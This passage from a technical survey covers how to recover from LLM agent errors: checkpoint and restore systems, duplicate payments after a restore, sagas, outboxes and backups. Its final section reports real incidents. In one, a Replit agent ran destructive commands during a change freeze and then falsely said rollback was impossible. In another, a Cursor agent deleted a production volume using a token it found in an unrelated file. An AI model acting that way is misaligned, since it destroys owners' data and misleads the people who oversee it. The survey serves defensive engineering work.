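*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery system that lets the agent decide when to go back and how far. AgentRewind saves a checkpoint each time the model is about to make a decision. Each checkpoint pairs the current context with a snapshot of the files in the agent's workspace. The system stores these snapshots outside the workspace.

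When the agent judges that it can't make further progress, a restore proceeds as follows:

1. The agent asks for a list of restore points. Each entry summarises one model output, the tool calls that followed it and the files they changed. The agent can choose from up to 80.
2. The agent picks a point and writes a note to its earlier self. The note says what the failed attempt tried, which assumptions turned out to be false and what to do differently.
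3. The harness ends the current process and starts a new one.
4. It returns the files to the snapshot. It deletes files created since then, brings back deleted ones and reverses edits.
5. It rebuilds the context from its log. It doesn't run the earlier model or tool calls again, so their side effects don't happen twice.
6. It adds the new note to the context, along with the notes from any earlier restores, and calls the model.

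The agent's only record of the failed attempt is therefore its own notes. This keeps the context short and removes misleading intermediate conclusions, but a mistake in the notes will carry over to the next attempt.

AgentRewind restores only the workspace files and the context. It can't undo network requests or changes in outside services, and it doesn't save running processes.

### What AgentRewind gained

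Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a benchmark of 82 engineering tasks adapted from five existing collections. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements that a program checks in order. The agent never receives the checklist. When it submits its work, it learns only about the first requirement it failed, and can then try again. A run fails after five consecutive submissions fail on the same requirement.

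The researchers compared four ways of responding to a failed submission, running each three times:

| Strategy | Tasks solved, GPT-5.4 | Tasks solved, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a model reviewing every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

One task shows why returning partway can beat both continuing and starting again. The agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and catalogue a set of test files, six of which were deliberately broken and had to stay that way. All three runs that the researchers describe went wrong around the catalogue step:

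- The agent that continued had run the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six files with valid images. It tried to recreate the broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals.
- The agent that started again got the original files back each time but lost its finished repairs. It failed in all 26 restarts.
- AgentRewind made the same mistake with the mode, then returned to the moment before it ran the program. It kept the repairs, and its note warned against the wrong setting. It met all ten requirements.

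The gain was smaller on tasks that agents usually finish quickly and on the established benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. MettleBench somewhat favours recovery systems, because its tasks include many operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, such as discarding old versions of code. With GPT-5.4 mini, the advantage over starting again could have been due to chance.

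Zhuang and colleagues measured run length in model and tool calls but gave no figures for tokens or money, so the cost of running AgentRewind is unclear. They also set no limit on steps, tokens or the number of restores. AgentRewind kept improving after the other strategies had levelled off, so an operator with a fixed budget might gain less. Adapting the system to each harness took 150 to 300 lines of code.

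The method also relies on a checker to alert the agent when its work has failed. The refund agent has no such checker for most of its decisions. A customer may never report an overpayment, so nothing would prompt the agent to return to an earlier state.

### When a restore repeats the error

Suppose the refund agent misreads the shop's policy at step 2 and decides that all cracked items qualify for a refund without a photograph. It notices a problem at step 9, and the harness restores it to step 6. The false belief is still in the context, so the agent will probably make the same decision again. Going back to step 1 won't help if the policy text is ambiguous and the model reads it the same way.

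Wang and colleagues judged that a restore alone would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs, and Shah and Kathrotia cite tests with planted faults in which blind retries repeated the same errors. A restore needs to come with new information, such as a corrected instruction, a fresh record from the database or a note on what failed.

AgentRewind's results support this. The researchers removed one part of the system at a time and ran GPT-5.4 on the same tasks:

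| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Without the note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| No restore at all | 62.2% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than an agent that never rolled back. Without the note, the agent was likely to repeat its mistake, and without the file restore, its context no longer matched the files in its workspace.

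Even the full system often failed to rescue a run that was badly stuck. In a test of 50 runs that had ended in repeated failure, each agent got another chance from the same state. Agents recovered in 8% of cases when they could only continue, and in 30% when they could also go back.

### Speed and coverage

Saving a sandbox's full state after every turn can be slow. When Wu, Chang and colleagues did this for 96 sandboxes on one machine, Claude Code's tasks took up to 3.78 times as long. Starting again after a crash was faster than saving this often.

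Crab reduces this overhead by saving less often. It monitors the operating system during each turn and checks whether any change to files or processes remains at the end. If a command only reads a file, Crab saves nothing. Up to 87% of turns left nothing to save. On 2,063 hand-labelled turns, Crab never missed a change that a restore would need.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes each save and restore faster. In its tests, an average step changed about 0.005% of the sandbox's file data and 12% of its process memory, so copying everything is mostly wasted effort. To save, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of files, adds a new layer on top that records only later changes, and keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process. To restore, it switches back to the old layer and starts a new process from the frozen copy.

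| | DeltaBox | Crab |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Trying many paths and going back often | Recovering from crashes on crowded machines |
| What it covers | Task files and the agent's working process | The sandbox's files and processes |
| Time to save | 11 milliseconds | Usually about 0.1 seconds, occasionally 1 second |
| Time to restore | 2 milliseconds, or 9 if the frozen copy is gone | Under a second in most cases, including a save |
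| Effect on total time | 1–2% of the run | At most 1.9% longer than a run without a crash |

Both systems do most of their saving while the agent waits for the model, so saving rarely causes a noticeable delay. The two teams used different tasks and machines, so their times show little more than the scale of the difference. *Planarian* (2026) describes another system that pairs saved files with saved processes and can work with different harnesses.

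The saved files and process have to come from the same moment. DeltaBox saves both while the agent is idle after an action, and resumes a restored process only after restoring the files. Crab sometimes has to combine newer files with an older copy of the agent. It then answers the agent's repeated requests to the model with saved replies until the agent has caught up, without rerunning any commands.

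Crab can also let the agent restore its sandbox by calling a tool. In one recorded run, an agent spent minutes trying to stop a program that was blocking a network port. The researchers estimate that restoring the sandbox would have cut the run from 434 to 307 seconds. They calculated this by replacing the clean-up steps with a one-second restore, so the estimate doesn't show whether an agent would choose to restore at the right moments.

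The refund agent handles a few short cases and can wait a second for a restore, so speed matters little. The restore does need to include the agent's entire conversation and all its notes. A more serious problem is that neither system can undo a payment.

### How a restore can pay a customer twice

If the connection drops and the harness resends a refund request, the request's idempotency key lets the payment service return the stored result instead of paying the refund again.

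This works as long as the second request carries the same key. After a restore, it may not:

1. A customer reports a cracked lid on a $140 order. The agent requests a $40 refund with the key `lid-a7`, and the service pays.
2. The harness crashes while the agent is writing the confirmation email.
3. The harness restores the checkpoint from just before the refund, so the context has no record of the payment.
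4. The model requests the refund again. It writes a slightly different request, with the key `lid-c2`.
5. The service has never received that key, so it pays another $40.

The refund rule doesn't catch this because the two payments total $80, which is less than the price of the order and below the $100 limit. Setting the model to give its most likely answer doesn't reliably solve the problem either, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change its output. A harness that creates a new random key for each call has the same weakness.

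*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the problem with Claude Code running the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The test covered only one model, and the restore point was deliberately set just before the payment, so the result shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does in practice.

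The researchers also found at least 45 reports of related problems in 12 frameworks and agents. LangGraph users reported that tools ran again when a workflow resumed, CrewAI users reported that it sent emails again, and users of the automation tool n8n reported that retries charged customers repeatedly. Some of these reports concern ordinary bugs that made an agent run twice without any restore. None of the 12 products guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

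Crab's approach to interrupted commands carries a similar risk. If a sandbox crashes while running a command from an agent outside it, Crab restores the sandbox and sends the command again. This is correct for a file edit, because restoring the sandbox undoes the edit. But if the command had already reached a payment service, sending it again could make the payment twice.

### Recognising an action that has already happened

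ACRFence, the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose, would sit between the agent and its tools and record every irreversible call. After a restore, a small model would compare each new call with the record. It would ignore details that normally change, such as reference numbers and times, and compare those that show the call's purpose, such as the amount and the recipient.

If the new call has the same purpose as the old one, ACRFence returns the old result without running the call. If the purpose differs, it blocks the call, shows the agent the earlier call and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch of the run. If the call relies on an approval or token that the agent has already used, ACRFence warns the agent first.

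The researchers have not yet built ACRFence, and the model it would use for comparisons could make mistakes. For example, if the same customer later reports a cracked jug, a second $40 refund may be correct even though it looks identical to the first. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) presents a related system that works inside the framework's own save-and-resume code, along with machine-checked rules for how resuming should behave.

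The shop can avoid most of the guesswork if the harness creates the key from facts that don't depend on the model's wording. If each complaint has a case number, the key might be `refund-order5531-case881`. A restored agent that repeats the refund gets the same key, and a refund for the cracked jug gets a different one because the jug has its own case number. If the key matches but the amount has changed, the harness should hold the call for a person to review.

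### The log that a restore must never erase

The trace already records each call with its approval and result. For a safe restore, entries for calls with external effects must also include their idempotency keys. These entries must be stored in a log outside the checkpoint, where the agent can't change them and a restore can't delete them.

When the harness restores the refund agent, it first checks any unconfirmed refunds with the payment service, as it does after a stop. It then restores the context, files and notes, but leaves the log and the list of used approvals unchanged. Finally, it adds the relevant entries to the agent's context: "The $40 refund for case 881 has been paid. The customer has not received an email." The agent can then finish the case.

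A log prevents simple repeats, but it isn't enough to tell whether a particular restore is safe. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase and authorises payment to supplier R. Then it returns to the checkpoint to consider supplier L. A harness that used only the restored state might request a second approval or pay both suppliers.

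The paper gives an algorithm for checking a restore before it takes effect. For the refund case, it would work like this:

1. List every way the task could still finish. The agent could reuse the earlier refund and send the email, or pay a new refund and send the email.
2. Remove those that break a rule, given what the log already contains. The shop allows one refund per case, so the second option goes.
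3. Remove any remaining option that could leave a required result impossible to complete. The customer must still receive an email, so the agent may not close the case without one.
4. If anything is left, allow exactly those options. Otherwise, refuse the restore and give a proof that no safe way to continue exists.

Zheng and colleagues prove that this check accepts a restore exactly when the harness can enforce a safe way to continue. The options it returns include every safe one, so it doesn't restrict the agent unnecessarily. The same result covers splitting a run into branches and merging them. The researchers also checked the core of the argument in the proof language Lean and tested the program on workflows with 2 to 128 possible results.

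They also prove that saving every call and approval isn't enough, because the log must record which calls refer to the same real-world action. Two logs with identical calls and approvals can require opposite decisions, depending on those links. As in the example of the lid and the jug, the text of a second $40 request doesn't show whether it repeats the first refund or concerns a new complaint.

A decision can become outdated too. If another part of the system makes a payment between the check and the restore, the harness has to check again. It must also switch to the new rules in a single step, so that no call runs under a mixture of old and new rules.

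The guarantee holds only if every tool call passes through the harness and the harness is configured in advance with the calls the task may involve, their order, and the results the task requires. The outside service must also detect repeated requests or report what it has done. The shop can meet these conditions because its agent has a handful of tools and one kind of task. They are much harder to meet for a programming agent with a general shell.

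## Undoing or holding back actions in outside systems

Restoring the refund agent to an earlier state doesn't undo its payments or emails. The shop can either offset such an action afterward with a new one or delay it until the harness has checked the whole task. The right choice depends on the action.

### Which actions can be undone

| Kind of action | Example | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
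| Reversible | Editing a customer note | Writing the saved old text back |
| Compensable | Paying a $140 refund | A new transaction, which may cost money or fail |
| Irreversible | Sending an email | Nothing works; the agent can only send a correction |

An action can move from one row to another over time. The payment service may be able to cancel a refund within minutes but need the customer's agreement a day later. The shop can stop an email only while its own mail server still holds it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that every tool declare the action that reverses it, who may carry out that action, what it costs and how long it stays possible. The declaration covers disclosure separately, because information can't be taken back once someone has read it.

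GoEX, a 2024 design by Patil, Zhang and colleagues for running autonomous language-model applications, was an early statement of this approach. According to *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), it proposes undoing actions and confining their damage where the tools support it. The shop might undo a payment with a cancel command in the payment tool, and might limit the damage with a token that can pay out only a small sum. GoEX has no rule for deciding when the effects of several related calls may become final. Later systems try to supply one.

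### Sagas

In 1987 the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a pattern for tasks that run too long to lock all their data until the end. A saga splits the task into steps T1, T2, …, Tn. Each step takes effect immediately and has a matching compensation, C1, C2, …, Cn. If step k fails, the software runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order:

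C(k−1), C(k−2), …, C1

Suppose the shop wants the cracked coffee machine back before it closes the case. The refund then has three steps:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open a return record in the shop's database | Close the record |
| 2 | Book a courier to collect the machine | Cancel the courier, for an $8 fee |
| 3 | Pay the $140 refund | Ask the payment service to cancel the refund |

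If the payment service rejects step 3 because the customer's card account is closed, the harness cancels the courier and then closes the return record. The shop loses $8, but no driver will collect a machine whose owner hasn't been paid. The agent can ask the customer for another account and start again.

The safest order puts the step that is hardest to undo last. If the agent had paid first and the courier had then refused the address, the harness would have had to get $140 back from the customer.

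A compensation can fail too. Suppose the courier company replies that the van has already left. If the harness closes the return record anyway, the warehouse will receive a parcel that matches nothing in its database. The harness should retry the cancellation in case the fault was temporary. If that fails, it should stop, leave the record open and give staff a list of what remains to be done.

An accurate list depends on the harness detecting the failure. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 600 test transactions in which they made compensations fail 30% of the time. Their system, also called Atomix, correctly identified the 43 transactions that had left something behind. In a similar test with this labelling turned off, it reported 36 such transactions as clean.

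A saga starts compensating only when a step reports a failure. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, every step succeeds and nothing triggers an undo until somebody notices.

### SagaLLM

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapted the saga to teams of language-model agents. In its design example, agents with a budget of $5,000 plan a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. They book a flight, a hotel, a train, a second hotel and a flight home, and the compensation for each booking is to cancel it. The software records which bookings depend on which, so after a failure it can work out what to cancel and have the agents replan only that part. Separate checking agents, each with a short context, test the plan against its constraints.

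In March 2025, Chang and Geng gave four models two scheduling problems, each with and without a disruption. The models wrote plans but made no real bookings. In one problem, a family had to have Thanksgiving dinner at 6 pm, and the disruption was a three-hour delay to a relative's flight. Claude 3.7's new plan left the oven unattended and moved dinner to 6:30, although the instructions ruled out both. In the other, the disruption was a traffic alert at 1 pm, and DeepSeek R1 responded by sending a driver to an airport he had already reached at 12:40.

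SagaLLM keeps completed actions in a log that replanning can't change, which should prevent the second kind of mistake. But the paper compares individual schedules and reports no success rates or overhead. It says only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, yet it also describes the plan from OpenAI's o1 as feasible. The experiments support keeping a fixed record of completed actions but provide little evidence about how well compensation works.

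### Holding actions in an outbox

An outbox is a store in which outgoing actions wait until the harness releases them. For the refund agent, it would work like this:

1. The agent calls the email tool. The harness saves the message, the recipient and an idempotency key, and tells the agent that the email is queued.
2. The agent finishes the case, and the harness closes the set so that nothing can join it after the check.
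3. The harness checks all the waiting actions together.
4. It releases them if they pass and discards them if they don't.

Checking all the calls together can reveal errors that no single call contains. An email promising $140 and a refund of $40 are each acceptable on their own, but together they show that the agent has made a mistake.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a system outage. The agent reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them and prepares a message for the staff's chat channel. Each call looks routine, but the message may reveal the key. The Cordon system records which earlier results each result came from, so it can trace the message back to the logs. It also makes file changes in a temporary copy and applies them to the real folder only if the whole task passes.

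Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect, and ran them with DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Protection | Stopped in time | Noticed afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapted versions of existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the workflows resemble ordinary agent mistakes, such as a clean-up command that deletes far more files than it should. But the researchers designed them around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for, so the perfect score doesn't show how it would do with unfamiliar errors. Cordon didn't noticeably reduce success on ordinary tasks. On a subset of τ-bench, which simulates customer service, agents succeeded in 90.0% of cases with Cordon and 87.5% without it.

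### What holding back costs

Chen and colleagues report that Cordon cut the average task time by 25% to 28%, excluding time spent waiting for approval. With the wait included and every request approved, the average rose 23%, from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. Cordon saved time by stopping dangerous runs early, so a team whose cases are mostly harmless should expect a smaller gain.

A longer wait gives staff more time to catch errors. In the earlier example, the agent issued one wrong $40 refund a minute for 40 minutes before staff stopped it, at a cost of $1,600. If every refund had waited an hour in the outbox, staff could have cancelled all 40. However, every customer with a valid claim would also have waited an hour.

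Holding back actions fails when the agent needs a real reply to continue. Suppose a customer has bought two coffee machines and the agent writes an email to ask which one is cracked. The agent can't finish the case without an answer, but the customer won't receive the email while it is held in the outbox. The harness has to check and release the email separately, then treat the remaining actions in the case as a new set.

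Similarly, an agent that sees only that a refund is "queued" can't tell whether the card account is still open, so it may write an email confirming a refund that later fails. The harness should therefore release the payment first, and the email only after the payment service has confirmed the refund.

Even a set of actions that has passed its checks can end up only partly released. If one email goes out and the mail server then rejects the next, the harness can't recall the first. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software on the agent's side can prevent this. The outside services would have to cooperate, for example by letting the harness reserve every action before confirming any of them, which ordinary email doesn't support.

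A crash during release makes it unclear which actions have already gone out. Cordon resends an action that may have left the outbox only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Otherwise it records the case for review or compensation.

### Atomix: run some actions, hold others

Atomix combines compensation with an outbox. For each tool, a developer writes a short adapter that specifies what the tool affects and whether its actions can be undone. When an agent books a holiday, Atomix makes the flight, hotel and car reservations immediately because the agent needs the real confirmations, but it holds back the confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

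Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with emails that should never have gone out, because the task had failed, timed out or been cancelled in some other way before completion:

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly labelled | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Every method delivered all 500 valid emails. The saga did badly because it can only react after an email is sent. Two other methods that hold emails back also sent no invalid ones, but they needed about 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

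The advantage was smaller for task completion. On 30 retail tasks from τ-bench, the researchers made 30% of tool calls go wrong, a rate chosen to stress the methods. GPT-4.1 completed 57% of the tasks cleanly with Atomix and 53% when the harness restored a checkpoint and tried again, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With six other methods, including the saga, it completed between 0% and 7%. The researchers wrote their own versions of the competing methods, so these results don't measure commercial products that use similar ideas.

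Atomix added about 8 microseconds to each step, which is negligible compared with a model call. But it doesn't check whether an action is right. In a separate test, it let through all 22 invalid actions that agents attempted. With a check added before release, it let through none. The shop would have to write that check itself, and the check would miss the same kinds of errors as any other rule or model check.

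### When someone has already used the result

Suppose the refund agent gives $50 of store credit to the wrong customer. By the time staff notice, the customer has spent $30 of it on coffee filters. If the harness takes back the full $50, the account will be at minus $30. The shop could take back the remaining $20 and accept the loss, or cancel the filter order too if it hasn't shipped. Software can't choose between these options without a policy, but it can detect the conflict by comparing the current balance with the one it recorded after issuing the credit.

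*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem inside an agent's own task. In its example, one part of the task reads three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, and another part picks a time and sends the invitations. The software then detects that the calendar data was out of date. It could restore and rerun the first part alone, but the new list might not include the time in the invitations.

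DART, their recovery system, makes a series of checks before it restores anything:

1. It identifies the part of the task that failed. If it can't tell, it doesn't attempt a partial restore.
2. It finds the checkpoints within that part that people have approved as sensible places to resume.
3. It rules out any checkpoint whose restoration would undermine finished work that used the failed part's output.
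4. It rules out any that would require undoing an action marked as irreversible.
5. It restores the latest checkpoint left. If there is none, it blocks the partial restore and reruns the whole task.

Tests of DART covered navigation, scheduling and diagnosis tasks, with failures placed after the agent had committed some of its work. DART recovered in all the main cases and usually repeated only one or two steps. A full rerun also succeeded, but in the scheduling tasks it repeated 29 steps and took a median of 34.7 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for DART. Returning to the start of the failed part never worked. In one comparison, a restore built on the LangGraph framework failed where DART succeeded.

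A safety audit covered 47 attempted partial restores in five kinds of task. DART allowed 35, none unsafe, and blocked 12, all correctly. With only 35 allowed restores, the true rate of unsafe ones could still be as high as 10%. The researchers also wrote the checks that produced these verdicts. In a further navigation test with several models, DART succeeded only 80% of the time with a GPT model. When nothing failed, its bookkeeping added 19 to 46 milliseconds to a run.

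DART reacts only to failures that produce a visible error, so it would miss the misplaced store credit. A full rerun, which Yang and colleagues describe as always safe, is safe for the shop only if the payment service detects the repeated refund and doesn't pay it again.

Atomix makes later work wait to prevent such conflicts. Before it finalises an action, it checks that all earlier work on the same order has finished and that the facts the agent read are still current. In one test, four agents worked on the same orders at once, some cancelling them while others changed the address. Locking an order only during each call left about five conflicts per run, because another agent could change the order while the first was still planning. Atomix had no conflicts. Locking the order for an agent's whole task also prevented them, but added an average wait of 112 milliseconds.

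This works only for agents whose calls go through Atomix. A customer can spend store credit as soon as it appears, even before the agent's task is final. If the credit isn't urgent, the shop can avoid this conflict by keeping it in the outbox until the case closes.

### Who writes the compensations

For a shop with a few tools, a developer can write each compensating action in advance and test it in the payment service's test environment. Atomix and DART both take this approach, Atomix with adapters that developers write and DART with rules that people review before the agent runs.

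Other systems automate more of the work. *POLAR* (2026) searches a structured description of the tools for a sequence of calls that would reverse a proposed action, and blocks the action if its reversibility score is too low. The paper also describes STRATUS, in which a dedicated undo agent keeps a list of executed actions and can reverse them if a repair makes things worse. Wang and colleagues note that Planarian records a compensating action for each remote change and runs these actions when it rolls back, which assumes that they exist and will succeed.

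Researchers disagree on how SagaLLM gets its compensations. *POLAR* says a language model writes them when it plans the task, but Ding and colleagues say the system assumes they already exist. Chang and Geng's own travel example pairs each booking with a cancellation under the existing policy of the airline, hotel or railway, but doesn't explain clearly who turns that policy into code.

The papers on SagaLLM, Atomix, Cordon and DART don't measure how often a model writes a correct compensation. Ding and colleagues surveyed the field in June 2026 and found no shared benchmark for comparing recovery systems of this kind. *UndoBench* (October 2026) tests an agent's recovery separately from its skill at the task. It introduces one fault at a time, and according to the paper, a high score doesn't guarantee that an agent can handle failures that trigger one another.

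People make mistakes in these descriptions too. Mohammadi and colleagues planted errors in Atomix's adapters and ran 200 trials with each:

| Error in the adapter | Result in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Lists more resources than the tool affects | No harm, though other work may wait longer |
| Lists too few resources | 66 conflicting changes |
| Labels an irreversible action as reversible or another wrong type | 17 irreversible actions released wrongly |
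| Leaves out the compensation | 35 effects left in place, with an alert |

When in doubt, a developer should therefore treat an action as irreversible and assume that it affects more than expected. When the agent acts, the shop should also save the details that a compensation will need, such as the courier's booking number and cancellation deadline. If a model has to find them later, they may no longer be in its context.

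A model can still help with unusual cases by proposing a compensating action for a person to review. The proposal should go through the same permission checks as any other action, because a mistaken compensating action can do as much damage as the original error. For example, a charge meant to recover a refund could go to the wrong customer's card.

### What remains after a successful undo

A saga can run every compensation correctly and still not restore the original state. The courier keeps the $8 fee. If the shop paid a refund and then reversed it, the customer has two extra lines on their bank statement and may have spent the money in between. If the payment involved a currency conversion, the two amounts may not match because the exchange rate changed.

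Undoing an action may also require correcting the agent's messages about it. If the shop reverses a refund after the customer has read the email confirming it, the customer will still think the refund stands, even though the payment records are correct. The harness should treat correcting the email as part of the reversal and keep the case open until the correction has gone out. It should also add the reversal to the customer's record, or the next agent may find only the original email and promise the refund again.

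Disclosed information is the hardest case. If the agent sends one customer's address to another, the shop can apologise and ask the recipient to delete the message, but the recipient may already have read or copied it. No later action can undo the disclosure, so the harness has to check the recipient and contents before sending the email, and refer doubtful cases to a person for approval.

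## Backups and delayed deletion for data an agent destroys

Deleting a database, unlike disclosing an address, can be fully reversed if a copy exists where the agent couldn't delete it. In three well-known incidents, a coding agent erased a company's live data, and each owner at first feared that some or all of it was permanently lost.

### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with the Replit platform's agent. According to SaaStr, he hadn't realised that the app's test and live versions shared one database. During a freeze on changes, the agent received empty query results and ran destructive commands on the live data. It then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. LatestLY reports that he tried one anyway and it worked.

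In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and lists what it manages in a state file. He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform created duplicates of existing infrastructure. Grigorev asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, then copied over an archive containing the old state file. The agent loaded the file and ran `terraform destroy`, which deleted everything listed in it, including the live database of his course platform, DataTalks.Club.

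In April 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem in the test system of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, gives his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, using a token it found in an unrelated file. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system.

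| | Replit | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Build an app | Remove duplicate infrastructure | Routine work in the test system |
| Access used | The platform's direct connection to the live database | AWS access through Terraform | A token made for managing web domains |
| What the agent deleted | Records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies | 2.5 years of coursework, the servers and all automatic snapshots | The live database and its attached backups |
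| Instructions | A freeze, with eleven warnings in capitals | Delete only the duplicates | Rules against guessing and against destructive commands |
| What brought the data back | Replit's rollback | A snapshot that AWS support found, after 24 hours | Railway's own backups, after about three days |

The instructions varied in strictness. Lemkin had plainly forbidden any change. Grigorev saw the agent propose the destroy command and let it run because the proposal sounded logical. The PocketOS rule that the agent quoted afterwards named only destructive commands in Git, a version-control program, so it didn't literally cover deleting a storage volume.

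Most of these details come from the owners. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The Stack reports that he also said backups and a one-click restore had existed all along. The false statement about rollback could therefore have led Lemkin to give up on data he could still recover. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a claim. Replit has since begun separating test and live databases automatically.

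Grigorev is the source for AWS's part. He blames himself and notes that the agent had advised him to keep the two projects separate. Crane and Railway disagree about the PocketOS token. Crane writes that every Railway token had full control. Abdelwahab replies for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that narrower tokens existed but the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious.

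### How one call removed the data and its backups

PocketOS kept its database on a single Railway volume, and Railway stored the backups with that volume. The agent sent one `volumeDelete` request. Railway's software accepted the token and immediately deleted the volume and everything that belonged to it, including the backups. The newest copy Crane could use was three months old. He restored it and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

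Abdelwahab instead writes that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disasters, and customers don't control those copies. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane confirming on 27 April, three days after the deletion, that Railway had recovered the data.

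A person who deleted the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to cancel the deletion. Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced the same delay for deletion requests sent by software, and Abdelwahab says the company now delays deleting the backups too.

In a soft delete, the service marks the volume as deleted and starts a timer, but keeps the data. If someone undoes the deletion before the timer runs out, the service removes the mark. Otherwise, it erases the data.

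The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion before the delay ends. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 pm on a Friday, the 48 hours run out on Sunday evening, before the staff return. The agent must also be unable to end the delay early. Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection, which makes AWS refuse to delete a database until someone switches the protection off, but he points out that a command can still switch it off. A soft delete of volumes also doesn't help when an agent overwrites individual records, because the volume is never deleted.

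### Snapshots, change logs and separate copies

A snapshot records the data as it was at one moment. It is quick to make, but it is often stored in the same system as the original and can disappear with it, as Grigorev's did.

Point-in-time recovery combines a full backup with a log of every later change. Staff restore the backup and replay the log up to the moment before the mistake. Replit now keeps seven days of this history for live databases by default, and users can restore a database to any second in that period.

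A separately held backup is stored in another account, under credentials the agent doesn't have, so that no command available to the agent can delete it. It can contain snapshots, full backups or change logs.

Two measures describe a backup schedule. The recovery point is the latest moment to which staff can restore the data, and any work done after that is lost. The recovery time is how long the system stays down, including the time it takes to notice the problem.

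Suppose the shop makes a full backup at 2 am each night and stores it in a separate account. At 3 pm, the refund agent deletes the server that holds the order database. In the second column, the shop also copies its change log to the separate account every five minutes.

| | Nightly backup only | Backup and change log |
|---|---|---|
| Work lost | 13 hours | At most 5 minutes |
| Noticing the problem | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
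| Restoring the backup | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Replaying the log | None | 20 minutes |
| Checking the result | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Back in service | 4:15 pm | 4:35 pm |

The log keeps the shop closed for another 20 minutes but saves nearly 13 hours of orders.

These times are guesses until someone has practised a restore. Grigorev now runs a practice restore every night. AWS makes a backup at 2 am, and an hour later a program builds a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. The program runs a simple count on the new database, then stops it and keeps it as a spare until the next night. The count shows that the backup can be opened, but doesn't check whether its values are correct.

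The shop also has to decide how long to keep its copies. If an agent changes a price and nobody notices for eight days, a seven-day change log no longer contains the old price. Older daily backups cost less to keep than a long change log, and the shop can use them to recover the price.

### What a mistake costs inside the database

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) points out that in all three incidents, the copy that saved the data was in a layer the agent couldn't reach. Those deletions involved hosting platforms and deployment tools. The paper reports two measurements from the layer beneath, where an agent's commands reach the database software itself.

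In one test of backups, a script applied a fixed set of 22 mistakes to four common databases, with no model involved. The mistakes included dropping a table, deleting every row and running a clean-up meant for a test system on live data. Without a backup, 17 of the 21 mistakes that applied to PostgreSQL permanently destroyed protected records, as did 18 of 21 on both MySQL and MariaDB and 15 of 17 on SQLite. With the minimum backup that each database's makers recommend, no protected records were permanently lost.

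That result confirms that the recommended methods work, but the researchers took each backup just before the mistake, so no recent work was at risk. On MySQL and MariaDB, one of the mistakes created an administrator account that remained after the restore, so staff who recover one of these databases should check its list of users.

The script also tested a restricted account, which prevented every dropped table and every change to a table's structure. It prevented only a quarter of mass deletions and no mass updates, because an agent that edits records needs permission to delete and update them. A filter for dangerous commands stopped half of the mass deletions and all of the mass updates, but the same people wrote both the filter and the mistakes it was tested on. Neither control stopped the clean-up meant for a test system from running on live data, because each command in it was permitted.

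In the second measurement, six small open models worked as live agents on nine databases in 9,468 trials. In one task, the agent learned that the disk was 95% full and had to free space. The researchers protected every fiftieth live record and used software to compare the data before and after. The table gives the share of trials with permanent loss for the four main models, with 432 trials per database and setting. The last two columns leave out trials that destroyed only a spare copy of the orders, stored beside the originals.

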